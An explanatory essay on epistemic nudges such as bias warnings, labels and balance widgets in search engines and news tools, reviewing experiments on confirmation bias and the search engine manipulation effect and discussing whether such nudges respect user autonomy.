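# Epistemic nudges in digital tools: warning users about cognitive bias, and whether this respects their autonomy

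## What is an epistemic nudge, and which errors is it meant to correct?

An epistemic nudge is a change in how information reaches people that is meant to improve what they believe or how they inquire, while leaving all of the information available. For example, a search engine may label some of its results, a news site may show readers the political leaning of what they read, and a browser plugin may prompt someone scrolling through comments to consider what they have overlooked. The idea combines the nudge from behavioural economics, which is a mild influence on people's choices, with psychology's catalogue of cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make when they judge and decide. Most of the researchers building such tools work in human-computer interaction, and philosophers have begun to debate whether the tools treat their users properly.

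Suppose a woman is convinced that homework is useless. After arguing about it with a relative, she wants to read up, so she searches for whether homework is beneficial. She gets twelve results, six for homework and six against, with views on each side ranging from strong to mild. The four that agree with her most strongly carry a label warning that the item may reinforce her existing opinion and suggesting that she might choose another. A link leads to the Wikipedia entry on confirmation bias.

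This case closely resembles an experiment that Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021) describe in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, which used homework as one of four topics, along with milk, vegetarianism and school uniforms. Participants first rated their opinions on a seven-point scale, and only those with a firm view on at least one topic went on to the search page. There, each labelled result stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to say that she was aware of the risk. In *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) added a page on which the label appeared above a visible result, as it does for the woman with the homework question.

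### From choices to beliefs

The word "nudge" got its present sense from a 2008 book of that name by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define a nudge as any feature of the setting in which people decide that predictably alters their behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", a definition that Hansen and Jespersen (2013) take as their starting point in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*. In the standard example, which appears in *Choice Architecture* by Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, a director of school catering finds that children eat more of the food placed at eye level or at either end of the line than of the food in the middle. Putting the fruit at eye level would be a nudge, but taking the chips off the menu or doubling their price would not, because the first removes an option and the second significantly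 changes the economic incentives.

Hansen and Jespersen note that a definition excluding only changes to economic incentives would, read literally, count a 10,000-volt shock as a nudge. They therefore follow the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch in adding that a nudge must not appreciably increase the time, trouble or social disapproval involved in choosing the alternatives. Online, this condition usually decides whether a design counts as a nudge, because a search page can do little to deter users from a result except make it more trouble to reach. Users can still easily choose a result that is one click away, but probably not one behind five screens of questions.

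Nudges are harder to define when they target beliefs, because people do not ordinarily choose what to believe as they choose lunch from a menu. Piedrahita and Vermaire, in *Nudging for Judging that p*, observe that overwhelming evidence can make a belief irresistible without coercing anyone, so saying that a nudge "leaves you free to choose otherwise" means little here. They also point out that people can form perfectly good beliefs quickly and without reflection. If a friend takes a new phone out of his pocket, you believe at once that he has a new phone, and nobody would say he nudged you into believing it, because he showed you the phone. We therefore have to ask whether an influence on belief works by supplying evidence or in some other way, and philosophers have proposed competing definitions of a nudge on belief for this reason.

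An epistemic nudge also needs a different measure of success. Thaler and Sunstein judge a nudge by the interests of the person nudged, as that person sees them. The obvious standard for a belief is truth, but the designer of a search page about homework does not know the truth about homework, or at least should not build it into the page. The designer can aim instead to improve the quality of the inquiry. Rieger and colleagues take their standard from the epistemologist Hilary Kornblith, who holds that responsible beliefs come from actively gathering evidence and critically evaluating it. Their label is meant to change what users click on, in the hope that this later leads to better-founded opinions. But the woman could click on different results and still think exactly what she thought before, for no better reasons.

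### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. In the best-known experiment on biased interpretation, from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and selected 48 with firm and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure and give the original figures in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Every student read about two fabricated studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which finding. The students also read criticisms of each study, then rated how well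 it was done and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average quality rating of 1.5 and the opposing study −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. Each group also rated the study that supported its view as more convincing. Since either method could be paired with either finding, it is hard to attribute the difference to the methods themselves.

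Lord and his colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart, a claim that became at least as famous as their first. At the end of the session, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against. The evidence for this conclusion is much weaker, because all 48 students had read both studies, which left no comparison group for measuring either study's effect on opinion, and the shifts were the students' own reports of how they had changed. Guess and Coppock repeated the design online with 118 people and got much the same pattern, including biased ratings and self-reported polarisation. But they also randomly assigned other participants to different amounts of favourable and unfavourable evidence, and when they compared those groups, they found that people on both sides moved towards the evidence they had read.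 Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had earlier found that genuine polarisation does occur after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

The experiments suggest that the woman will judge an article in favour of homework harshly, perhaps unfairly, but still move a little towards its view. A search tool that gets her to open one therefore does some good. Steering her towards such articles would be a mistake if opposing evidence usually hardened people's opinions.

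Whether she opens it is a separate question from how she reads it. The 1979 experiment did not test the choice to open it, because the students had no say in what they read. Rieger and colleagues (in the earlier of their two papers) divide a search into querying, selecting results and making decisions from them, and confirmation bias can enter at each step. Their label targets the selection step. People using their search page opened on average a little over three of the twelve results and spent less than five minutes there, so they could easily have read only one side. Among the 80 people who saw the page without labels or hidden results, 58 per cent of clicks went to attitude-confirming results (those that agreed with the person's opinion before the search), compared with the 50 per cent expected from even-handed clicking. The lean is real but not enormous, at least on these topics and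 with a balanced page. A one-sided reading list does not by itself establish bias, because someone who picked three of the twelve results at random would draw all three from her own side about one time in eleven.

The woman's query may bias what she reads more than her choice of results does. If she types "why homework is useless", she probably won't get six results on each side, and she can't make up for that by clicking fairly. Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied such narrow searches on both search engines and AI chatbots in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. Prompting people to correct for the narrowness themselves had limited effect, but changing the algorithm to return broader results encouraged them to update their beliefs.

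### Availability bias

The second error, availability bias, has less to do with taking sides. It is the tendency to judge something as common or likely because examples come easily to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named it in *Availability* (1973). In their most quoted demonstration, they asked people whether certain consonants, including K, appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said first, although Tversky and Kahneman had chosen consonants that are more common in third place. Words that begin with K, such as king and kitchen, are easy to recall, but hardly anyone can search memory by third letter. People judged how many words there were by how easily they could think of them.

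FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful 2016 replication of this result. The roughly 2,900 participants again judged the first position more common, by about half a standard deviation.

Tversky and Kahneman thought it reasonable to judge frequency by recall, because things that come to mind easily are generally more frequent. The shortcut fails when something other than frequency makes them memorable. The woman may remember evenings of tears over a worksheet and forget the many evenings when homework took twenty minutes and did some good, and so overestimate how often it is a waste of time. Her reading can make the error worse, since three angry posts from parents can make the harm seem widespread. *CommSense* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a plugin that prompts people to reflect as they read online comments, describes how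 repeated exposure to similar content makes a topic feel familiar and leads users to give it too much weight. It also describes how platforms add to this by ranking content according to past engagement.

A label about confirmation bias does not address this error. The woman could open three results from each side and still let the one vivid story outweigh a table of averages. A tool meant to correct this would need a different prompt, such as one asking how many families the stories come from and who would never have written in.

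### Four kinds of nudge

A designer who wants the woman to read more widely can encourage this in several ways, which affect her differently. Hansen and Jespersen classify nudges by two criteria, one of which is the kind of thinking involved. They rely on dual process theory, which separates fast, effortless, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate, reflective thinking. Every nudge acts on automatic thinking at some point, if only by catching the eye. A reflective nudge does so to prompt deliberation, and the behaviour that follows is a choice. An automatic nudge changes behaviour without deliberation.

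The other distinction is between transparent and non-transparent nudges. A nudge is transparent if one could reasonably expect the person to work out its purpose and how it works from the nudge itself. Disclosure in a policy document is not enough. The table gives one of Hansen and Jespersen's examples for each combination, with a counterpart from the search page.

| | Transparent | Non-transparent |
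|---|---|---|
| **Reflective** | "Look right" painted on a London street; a warning label on a visible search result | A doctor's choice of words for the risks of two treatments; a summary of the homework debate worded to favour one side |
| **Automatic** | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane; a search result hidden behind a labelled button | A cafeteria rearranged so that diners come to the salad before the meat; an unannounced change in the ranking of results |

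The warning label is the easiest to classify, because its purpose is plain and it can hardly work unless the woman reads it and thinks about it. A hidden result resembles a printer set to double-sided by default, which Hansen and Jespersen count as automatic but transparent. The user notices the setting and can undo it, but the effect comes from the default and the small effort of changing it. The changed ranking resembles the cafeteria. The woman reads from the top, as people do, and cannot tell whether the engine has moved the pro-homework articles up. A notice at the top of the page would make the change transparent, though the ranking would still work mainly by position.

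Some designs fit more than one category, as Hansen and Jespersen admit. The homework experiment paired obfuscation, which hides a result until the user clicks, with a warning, so the design combined a reflective element with an automatic one. Rieger and colleagues worry that users inclined to quick, intuitive thinking may skip the warning and take whatever is visible. Only the hiding would then influence their choice, and a nudge that appears transparent would in effect be manipulation.

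The classification matters because the type of nudge affects how free people are in practice to resist it. Defenders of nudging often say that people remain free to do otherwise, which is true in principle. Hansen and Jespersen reply that nudgers intervene precisely where they think people fail to act on their considered preferences, so it is inconsistent to count on those same people to notice the nudge and resist it. Hansen and Jespersen think this freedom is most secure with transparent, reflective nudges.

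### Why autonomy comes into it

Autonomy, in the basic sense, means governing one's beliefs and actions by reasons one can recognise as one's own. The woman asked about homework and received, along with her answer, a comment on how she thinks that she had not requested. Whoever designed the label presumes, perhaps rightly, to know something about her reasoning that she has missed. But the label depends on the opinion she stated, not on how she formed it, and it would look the same if she had taught for twenty years and read every trial on the subject. Rieger and colleagues end their first paper by warning that designers should use measures such as obfuscation only for the user's benefit, for example when users have explicitly agreed to have their own biases mitigated.

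We can ask whether any such tool works, in the sense that people read, share or judge better because of it, and whether it respects the person using it. The answer to one question does not settle the other. Silently changing a ranking might greatly broaden the woman's reading without her knowing, and a very polite label might not change it at all.

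## How does a tool decide that a user is biased, and what does it then show?

Some tools warn about bias without establishing that anyone is biased. The labels on the homework page, for example, appear before the woman has clicked on anything. Before a tool can display anything about her in particular, it has to work out her opinion, classify each item, record which items she opens, score that record and compare the score with a threshold. An error at any step carries through to the warning.

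### Working out what the user thinks

The simplest method is to ask users, as the homework experiment did. But a tool that covers many topics would have to ask about each one. Self-reports also suffer from social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, as *Escaping the Filter Bubble* (Krämer, Hienert and colleagues, 2026) points out.

They tried to measure agreement physically instead. Their participants spent eight minutes searching German news about immigration while an eye tracker recorded which sentences they looked at and electrodes recorded their brain activity. The participants then rated how much they agreed with the sentences they had looked at longest. Activity in the theta band, a slow rhythm that earlier studies had linked to memory, was on average 0.72 standard deviations stronger for sentences they agreed with. But only five participants produced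 usable data, and the plausible range for the difference ran from −0.32 to 1.73, so there may be no effect. Even a perfect measurement would show only that someone agrees with a sentence, which does not by itself make them biased.

Reading habits are easier to record, but they are a poor guide to opinion. *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget* (Munson, Lee and Resnick, 2013) studied Balancer, a free Chrome plug-in that tracks the political lean of the news sites a person visits. Among users who also stated their politics, the correlation between ideology and the lean of their reading was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Inferring opinions from reading also makes the test circular. If the woman reads articles against homework and a tool infers from this that she opposes it, her reading is bound to match her supposed opinion, and almost everyone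 will look biased.

*CobWeb* (Das, Mehta and Lease, 2019) infers users' political leaning from how much they trust different news sources. The prototype is a fact-checking page with a slider for each source's reputation. As users adjust these sliders, another shows an estimate of their own leaning, from liberal to conservative. The estimate shifts by the change in a source's reputation multiplied by that source's bias score, which runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). Raising the reputation of a source scored −0.5 by 0.4, for example, moves the estimate 0.2 towards the liberal end. This method treats trust in a source as a sign of sharing its politics, so a user who raises a conservative paper's rating because its reporting has proved accurate gets the same shift towards the conservative end as a partisan who makes the same change.

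Ten people, probably most of them graduate students, tried CobWeb with fictional sources, and in some tasks they had to imagine holding a particular political view. The study therefore could not show whether the estimate was right about anyone. Nine of the ten tended to agree with the estimates, but only six correctly predicted the slider's position at least three times out of five. Many seemed to confuse a source's reputation with its bias. Eight found the slider useful for judging a claim, and eight reached the same verdict on the claim as the system, although Das and colleagues had told them it was typically right only 70 per cent of the time. People who accept an estimate they don't understand are unlikely to notice when it is wrong about them.

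### Classifying what the user reads

Balancer scores whole websites rather than individual articles. Munson and colleagues merged three existing sets of ratings and gave each site a number between −1 (most conservative) and 1 (most liberal). Fox News scored −0.77, ABC News −0.02 and the liberal site Think Progress 0.89. According to PBS's *When it comes to politics*, the tool covered more than 10,000 news sites and political blogs. Looking up a site's score is quick, which helps the feedback keep up with browsing, but every article gets the score of its site. A conservative column in a liberal newspaper therefore counts as liberal reading, as presumably does non-political content such as football results.

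For the woman's search, a tool would have to classify individual articles, because a newspaper's politics reveal little about the conclusion of any one article on homework. Some newer tools do this. Gardiner, in *Understanding Media Bias*, describes a University of Pennsylvania dashboard that rates articles and even sentences.

Language models can also classify the wording of a text. Kang, Noels and De Bie (2026) built Vigil, a browser extension that flags phrases likely to trigger a bias in the reader, such as loaded language or an appeal to authority. No benchmark for such triggers exists, so they tested it on news articles that human annotators had marked for propaganda techniques. About 63 per cent of the techniques it flagged matched the annotations. They designed it to flag cautiously because they think false alarms damage trust more than missed detections do. Vigil does not estimate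 the reader's opinion, so it can identify a possible trigger in the text but not whether that trigger has biased the reader. They leave user studies to future work.

### From clicks to a score

A record of clicks shows what someone opened, which may differ from what she read. Balancer's first version tracked which stories people opened from the link-sharing sites Digg and Reddit. Of the 178 people who installed it, only six opened enough stories in three months to complete the experiment, perhaps because the rest were content to skim the summaries. The later version covered browsing in Chrome but could not track activity in mobile apps. Someone who reads liberal papers on her laptop and conservative commentary in an app on her phone would therefore look like a liberal reader.

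Suppose the record is accurate, and the woman opens three of the twelve results on the homework page, all from the six that confirm her attitude. A simple score is the percentage of confirming results among those she opened minus the percentage on the page. Her score is 100 − 50 = 50 points, the highest possible on this page.

Someone choosing at random would get the same score about one time in eleven, because only 20 of the 220 ways to choose three results contain nothing but confirming ones (20/220, or 9.1 per cent). Now take someone who really does favour her own side, and who at every click is twice as likely to pick any given confirming result as any given opposing one. The chance that all three of her clicks are confirming is 12/18 × 10/16 × 8/14, or about 24 per cent. Three confirming clicks are therefore only about 2.6 times as likely from the biased user as from the random one,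 which makes them weak evidence. A tool that waited for this pattern would also miss the biased user three times out of four. (The share of its warnings that would be false alarms depends, in addition, on how many users are biased in the first place.)

More clicks would help, because random choice would produce six confirming clicks out of six only once in 924 times. But people opened about three results in the homework experiment, so a tool would have to combine many searches, which means keeping a longer record of what someone reads. It would also have to allow for the order of the results, because real users tend to start at the top rather than choose at random. If the first three results oppose homework, a user who opens all three may be following the ranking and not her opinions.

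Balancer gathers much more evidence, starting with a month of browsing history. It averages the site scores over all visits and converts the average to a scale from 1 (conservative) to 11 (liberal), with 6 as neutral. The median left-leaning user in the study made about 187 visits in four weeks and scored 7.30. Twenty more visits to neutral sites would have lowered that score to (187 × 7.30 + 20 × 6) ÷ 207, or 7.17.

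Because the score is an average, a person who reads only centrist news scores 6, and so does one who divides her time equally between the two extremes. The score also isn't based on what the user believes, so a conservative who mostly reads liberal newspapers is classed as unbalanced, even though she is mostly reading people she disagrees with. Balancer measures how lopsided someone's reading is, and confirmation bias is only one possible explanation for that.

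The last step before a tool displays anything is to compare the user's score with a threshold. Balancer recommends other sites when the score falls below 5 or rises above 7. Munson and colleagues had to pick some cut-off, but a reader who scores 7.1 is hardly more biased than one who scores 6.9.

### What the user sees

A tool can show users a display before they choose an item, while they read it, or afterwards. Munson and colleagues expect information to influence a choice most when users see it beforehand, but a later summary can show them a pattern they had not noticed. Displays also differ in how much information about the user they require.

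| Display | Example | What the tool needs | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on an item | Warning on an attitude-confirming search result | The user's opinion and the item's viewpoint | Before the user opens the item |
| Summary of the user's reading | Balancer's icon | A record of visits and a score for each site | After reading |
| Estimate of the user's leaning | CobWeb's slider | The user's trust in each source and the source's bias | While judging a claim |
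| Highlighted fallacies | Iffy-Or-Not | The text | While reading |
| Suggested sources or queries | Balancer's links; Iffy-Or-Not's searches | The user's score, or only the text | After or during reading |
| Question to reflect on | Iffy-Or-Not's "food for thought" | The text | While reading |

Some labels describe search results without warning the user about bias. Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, studied labels that show a program's prediction of whether each result supports, opposes or is neutral on the question. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) added the keywords behind each prediction. Users don't have to act on these labels, and can decide for themselves whether they have been reading only one side. A search engine can also re-rank its results, an approach that *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) lists alongside highlighting and query suggestions.

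Balancer's icon is a tightrope walker who tilts further as the user's reading becomes more lopsided. Munson and colleagues preferred it to a plain chart because it conveys that balance is desirable. In their field study, some users saw the feedback at once, while a control group saw it only after 28 days. Among roughly 600 left-leaning readers, scores fell by an average of 0.28 points with feedback and 0.15 without. For the median reader, the difference amounts to about four extra visits a month to a site such as Fox News, or 20 to a neutral one such as ABC News. The effect was statistically significant but small, with most people barely changing and some changing a lot.

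The study included only about 40 right-leaning readers, too few to reveal an effect of that size. Everyone in the study had chosen to install a tool that comments on the balance of their reading, so people who had not asked for the comment might respond less. Users with lopsided scores also saw links to other sites, so it is impossible to tell whether the tightrope walker or the links caused any change in their reading.

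*Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a browser extension that uses a language model to scan a page, such as a Reddit thread, for five fallacies: attacks on the person, appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, appeals to emotion, and claims that one thing caused another merely because the two occur together. The extension highlights each passage it finds and suggests search queries, with short summaries of what can be found online, and questions to consider, such as whether the author's tone is respectful. In a test on 630 short examples, most of them from student quiz websites, the model was right about 85 per cent of the time. It may do worse on real comments, where fallacies are seldom as clear as in quiz examples.

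Eighteen people read one Reddit post with the extension and another without it, and wrote responses to the passages they found most dubious. With the extension, they started an average of 4.1 searches instead of 2.9 and looked at 6.3 search results instead of 4.4, but these totals include the summaries inside the extension. They opened fewer sources through links, about 1.6 instead of 2.6. The extension evidently made it easier to look things up, but people seem to have relied more on summaries. They were about equally satisfied with their responses either way, and Lim and colleagues did not test whether participants' judgements were more accurate with the extension.

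In the interviews, participants pointed out unsupported statements that the extension had missed, and one worried that readers would assume everything without a highlight was accurate. Three admitted dismissing a statement as false because it contained a fallacy, although a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Few looked at the explanations during the task, because they had already learned the fallacies in the introduction. Another participant wanted an answer and was frustrated to get more questions.

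### Why availability bias is harder to detect

Unlike confirmation bias, availability bias produces no pattern that a tool can count, because no click records how someone gets from remembered examples to an estimate. After opening three angry posts from parents, the woman may conclude that homework makes most families miserable, or she may allow for the contented parents who never post. Her clicks are the same either way, and she may instead be misled by memories from home, which the tool cannot observe. A tool could ask her how common she thinks the problem is and compare her answer with a reliable figure, but even a large overestimate might come from a misleading article rather than a vivid memory.

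Researchers have barely begun to study how a tool could detect a user's biases. Boonprakong, Tag and Dingler (2022), in *Approaches to Identify Vulnerabilities to Misinformation*, describe attempts to detect confirmation bias with questionnaires, reading times, eye tracking and brain activity, but say that other biases have received little attention. Analysing the text instead is also difficult. Lim and colleagues planned to flag hasty generalisation, which is probably the fallacy closest to judging by a few vivid cases, but dropped it because the language model performed poorly on it.

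A tool can avoid having to judge whether a reader is biased by showing a base rate, meaning how common something is in the whole group. If 12 of 400 families in a survey report regular tears over homework, the tool could display that figure, 3 per cent, next to the three angry posts. This would help a reader who overestimates the problem and do little harm to one who doesn't. But the right number can be hard to find. An average across all schools could mislead a parent whose child's school sets three hours of homework a night, and for many questions nobody has collected the data.

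### What the public can use

The best-documented consumer products classify articles and outlets rather than the reader's thinking. Ground News, a news aggregator, shows what share of a story's coverage comes from outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Business of Balance* (2025) reports that when Florida moved to end school vaccine mandates in September 2025, the site listed 69 articles on the story, of which 55 per cent came from the centre, 37 per cent from the left and 5 per cent from the right.

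Ground News takes its ratings from three companies that measure bias in different ways. It shows readers which way coverage leans, but only paying users, who are a minority, can see how accurate it considers each outlet. It also has a feed called Blindspot for stories that one side covers much more than the other. Columbia Journalism Review reports a 2024 study in which the political scientist Curtis Bram surveyed more than 1,200 subscribers before and after they read four such stories. Three of the stories did not change subscribers' views, but one, about limits on Cuban refugees, made Republican subscribers more favourable to open refugee policies.

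In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* introduced Insights, a feature that uses AI to place opinion pieces on the political spectrum. Readers who click on it get a label such as "center left", a summary and counterarguments (Deseret News, 2025). Walfisz (2025) argued in *The end of the op-ed* that the feature undermines opinion journalism. A tool that adds another view to every article will sometimes add one that leaves readers worse off. Betts (2025) reported in *LA Times AI analysis removed from article just days after launch* that the newspaper removed Insights from one article a day after the launch. According to MediaPost's *'LA Times' Pulls 'Insights' Bias Analysis From An Article On The KKK*, the AI had described the Ku Klux Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" without going into its racism.

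The Los Angeles Times did not withdraw the feature entirely. In July 2026 its *L.A. Times Insights* page still described it, with a note that the paper's editorial staff do not create the analysis. By contrast, the published address of Prta, a research website that marked propaganda techniques in news articles, returned an error when Kang and colleagues checked it in March 2026.

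## Do bias warnings change which search results people read?

In experiments, people click less on search results that support their views when they see a warning about those results, but it is harder to say how much of this is due to the warning. Rieger and colleagues first tested the warning combined with hiding the results, then tried to separate the two in a second experiment.

### The two experiments

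As in the homework example, every participant had a strong opinion on the assigned topic. The twelve results appeared in random order, two for each of six positions from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. The first experiment had 282 participants and compared three versions of the page. The first version was normal. The second hid the four results that agreed most with the participant's opinion, each behind a warning and a button. The third hid four random results behind the same warning, so many of its warnings were misplaced.

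The second experiment had 307 participants and used new search results on the same topics. It also added two versions of the page that showed the warning above visible results. One version marked the four results that agreed most with the participant, and the other marked four random ones.

The table shows the average share of a participant's clicks that went to attitude-confirming results in each of the main versions. An even split would be 50 per cent.

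| Version of the page | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58% | 53% |
| Confirming results labelled and hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Confirming results labelled but visible | not tested | 41% |
| Random results labelled and hidden | 55% | 56% |

Labelling and hiding the confirming results cut the share by 24 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large (the p-values were below .001 and .004). Participants in the first experiment also marked results they would forward to a relative who wanted to form an opinion. Rieger and colleagues report in their earlier paper that 66 per cent of these agreed with the participant on the normal page, compared with 47 per cent on the page that hid confirming results.

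However, an eight-point lean towards the participants' own side (58 per cent) became a sixteen-point lean away from it (34 per cent). The second experiment had hardly any bias to correct, because 53 per cent is within sampling error of 50. Leaning towards the other side isn't necessarily bad. Someone convinced that homework is useless probably knows the case against it already, and may learn more by spending two clicks in three on the other side. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what share is best and that it probably depends on what the user knows. But a tool that treated any departure from 50 per cent as bias would have to warn these participants about the opposite bias.

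### What hiding could do without the warning

Hiding the four strongest confirming results could account for the entire drop in clicks on confirming results, even if nobody read the warnings, as Rieger and colleagues themselves suspected. Eight results remained visible, of which six opposed the participant's view and two mildly agreed with it. Participants who ignored the warnings and clicked at random among these eight would have chosen a confirming result 25 per cent of the time, which is lower than the 34 per cent observed.

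The estimate gets closer to the observed share if we include clicks on hidden results. In the second experiment, 12 per cent of clicks went to hidden results, averaged over the two pages that had them. If that figure also holds for the page that hid confirming results, and the other 88 per cent of clicks were spread at random over the visible results, the confirming share would be 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34, which matches the observed share. In the first experiment, 10 per cent of clicks went to hidden results, and the same calculation gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.325, against an observed 0.34.

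People don't click quite at random. On the normal page in the first experiment, a given confirming result was about 1.4 times as likely to be clicked as a given opposing one (58 divided by 42). If participants kept that preference among the visible results, hiding alone would bring the share of clicks on confirming results to about 38 per cent. The corresponding figure for the second experiment is 36 per cent. In both experiments, the warning could account for only the remaining two to four percentage points, which is about the size of the sampling error.

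The warning may still have had an effect. The calculation starts from the fact that people seldom opened hidden results, and the warning may be one reason they didn't. Of the participants who had hidden results on their page, 56 per cent never revealed any. Rieger and colleagues take this as a sign that many ignored the warning. But the warning advised people to choose another item, and someone who followed this advice would also never press the button, so the click data can't show who ignored the warning and who followed it.

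Two findings hint that carelessness played a part. Participants answered three questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a toothbrush and toothpaste cost $2.50 together and the toothbrush costs $2 more than the toothpaste, the toothpaste costs 25 cents, but 50 comes to mind first. Among those who got at most one question right, 68 per cent never revealed a hidden result, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. In the first experiment, the same warning also evidently deterred people less when they could see the labelled results without an extra click. When choosing what to forward, participants who saw these results openly gave them 21 per cent of their marks, compared with 12 per cent for those who had to reveal them first.

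### Does a label guide people while hiding manipulates them?

Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, while a label on a visible result encourages them to choose for themselves. As part of their case, they say the label works without hiding results, since the confirming share was 41 per cent with the label alone and 53 per cent on the normal page. They give a p-value for the label combined with hiding, but not for the label alone.

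The standard errors, which measure how much each average would vary from sample to sample, allow a rough check. They were 3 points for the label page and 4 for the normal page, so the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The 12-point gap is 2.4 times that. If this had been the only comparison, the p-value would be about .016, which most researchers would call significant. But five pages make ten pairs, and the more pairs one compares, the more likely it is that at least one differs by chance. Rieger and colleagues accounted for this with Tukey's test, which requires a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, so the effect of the label alone is probably not significant by their standard.

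The label may still work, since the best estimate is a drop of 12 points and anything from 2 to 22 is plausible. The experiment also can't show that the label alone is less effective than the label with hiding, because the gap between 41 and 34 per cent is only about 1.6 standard errors.

The other part of their case concerns misplaced warnings. Labels on random results did not seem to put people off when the results were visible, whereas hidden results put people off whether or not the warning was right. A sensible explanation is that a visible title lets people check the warning. If an article called "Ten reasons to set more homework" carries a label saying that it may reinforce her opinion, the woman can tell that the label is wrong, unless the page hides the title.

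To establish the pattern, though, one has to show that hiding makes a bigger difference on random results than on confirming ones. The p-value for this was .02, which missed the threshold of .005 that Rieger and colleagues had set in advance because they were testing ten hypotheses (.05 ÷ 10). They report the miss but draw the conclusion anyway. The contrast between guiding and manipulating is therefore not an established finding, but there is good reason to repeat the experiment with more people, because the threshold was very strict and .02 would have counted as a success in a study with a single hypothesis.

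Their worry about hiding results is better supported, and it doesn't depend on how well labels work. In the first experiment, hidden results made up a third of the page but drew only a tenth of the clicks, whether they were confirming or random. Whoever decides what to hide can steer readers in any direction, and a bias warning makes the steering look respectable.

### Clicks, opinions and missing participants

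The pages in the second experiment had no detectable effect on how far people's opinions moved (p = .18) or on how accurately people judged the bias in their own clicks (p = .55). Even people who saw the label seemed no better at recognising their own confirmation bias.

Overall, participants' opinions moved an average of 0.84 points towards the other side on the seven-point scale. But 104 people whom Rieger and colleagues had excluded because they opened no results moved just as far, by 1.01 points. The titles and summaries on the page may have been enough to sway them. Some of the movement may also be an artefact, because the study admitted only people with strong opinions, who had much more room to move towards the middle than away from it. Anyone who carelessly ticked an extreme box the first time would probably tick a milder one the second time, whatever they had read.

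What people click on may still affect what they come to think. *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Kulane and colleagues, 2024), a separate study of 255 people, found that changes of opinion were related to confirmation bias in people's clicks and to the strength of their initial opinion, but not to whether the ranking favoured one side. However, people chose what to click on, so their clicks may reflect their openness to changing their minds rather than cause the change.

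Rieger and colleagues also excluded many participants from the warning-label experiments, 228 of 510 in the first and 174 of 481 in the second. Some had no strong opinion or failed attention checks, but 137 in the first experiment and 141 in the second had spent less than a minute on the page or clicked on nothing. These people had already seen the page, so excluding them could distort the comparison. For example, the data would omit anyone who was so annoyed by a warning that they left at once. People who leave quickly or click on nothing would be common in ordinary use. Only about two-thirds of the participants in *Can You Tell Me?* viewed any search result.

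The remaining participants were crowd workers, recruited online and paid less than £2 for a single session. In the first experiment, half of them were aged 25 or under. People paid a fixed sum per task have a reason to take the quickest route, which could exaggerate the effect of hiding results. They may also try to do what seems expected of them, which could exaggerate the effect of the label. Participants only imagined having argued with a relative, so many may not have cared about the answer. It is hard to know how people searching for answers to their own questions would respond, especially after seeing the label many times.

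### Warning about the ranking instead

A search engine can also warn users about bias in its ranking rather than in their reasoning. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested such warnings with 3,600 people and a mock search engine before the British election of 2015. Most participants were American and knew little about the candidates, David Cameron and Ed Miliband. They read a short biography of each, then said whom they would vote for before and after searching for up to 15 minutes.

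All participants had access to the same 30 search results, half favouring Cameron and half favouring Miliband. A third of them saw the pro-Cameron results first, a third saw the pro-Miliband results first, and for the rest the results alternated. Some participants saw no alert, some saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and others saw the banner plus a mark beside each result showing whom it favoured.

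Epstein and colleagues measured the effect as the percentage rise in votes for the favoured candidate from before the search to after it. The table also shows the net number of votes gained, calculated from their counts of people who switched. Each column covers the 800 people who saw a biased ranking.

| | No alert | Banner | Banner and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
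| Net votes gained, out of 800 people | 153 | 88 | 52 |
| People who showed awareness of the bias | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Rise among those aware | 67.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Rise among the others | 36.8% | 23.6% | 13.3% |

The percentages in the first row are easy to misread because they are relative to the favoured candidate's initial supporters, rather than to the whole group. Without an alert, the candidate went from about 392 supporters to 545, a rise of 39 per cent but only 19 percentage points of the whole group. The gain was 11 points with the banner and 6.5 with the marks. The gap between the two measures is larger when a candidate starts with few supporters. If a candidate goes from 10 supporters in 100 to 18, support has risen by 80 per cent, although only eight people have moved. Zweig notes in *Watching the watchers* that Epstein has told journalists and readers that rankings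 can shift "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups". If that figure uses the same measure, it does not mean that eight voters in ten changed their minds.

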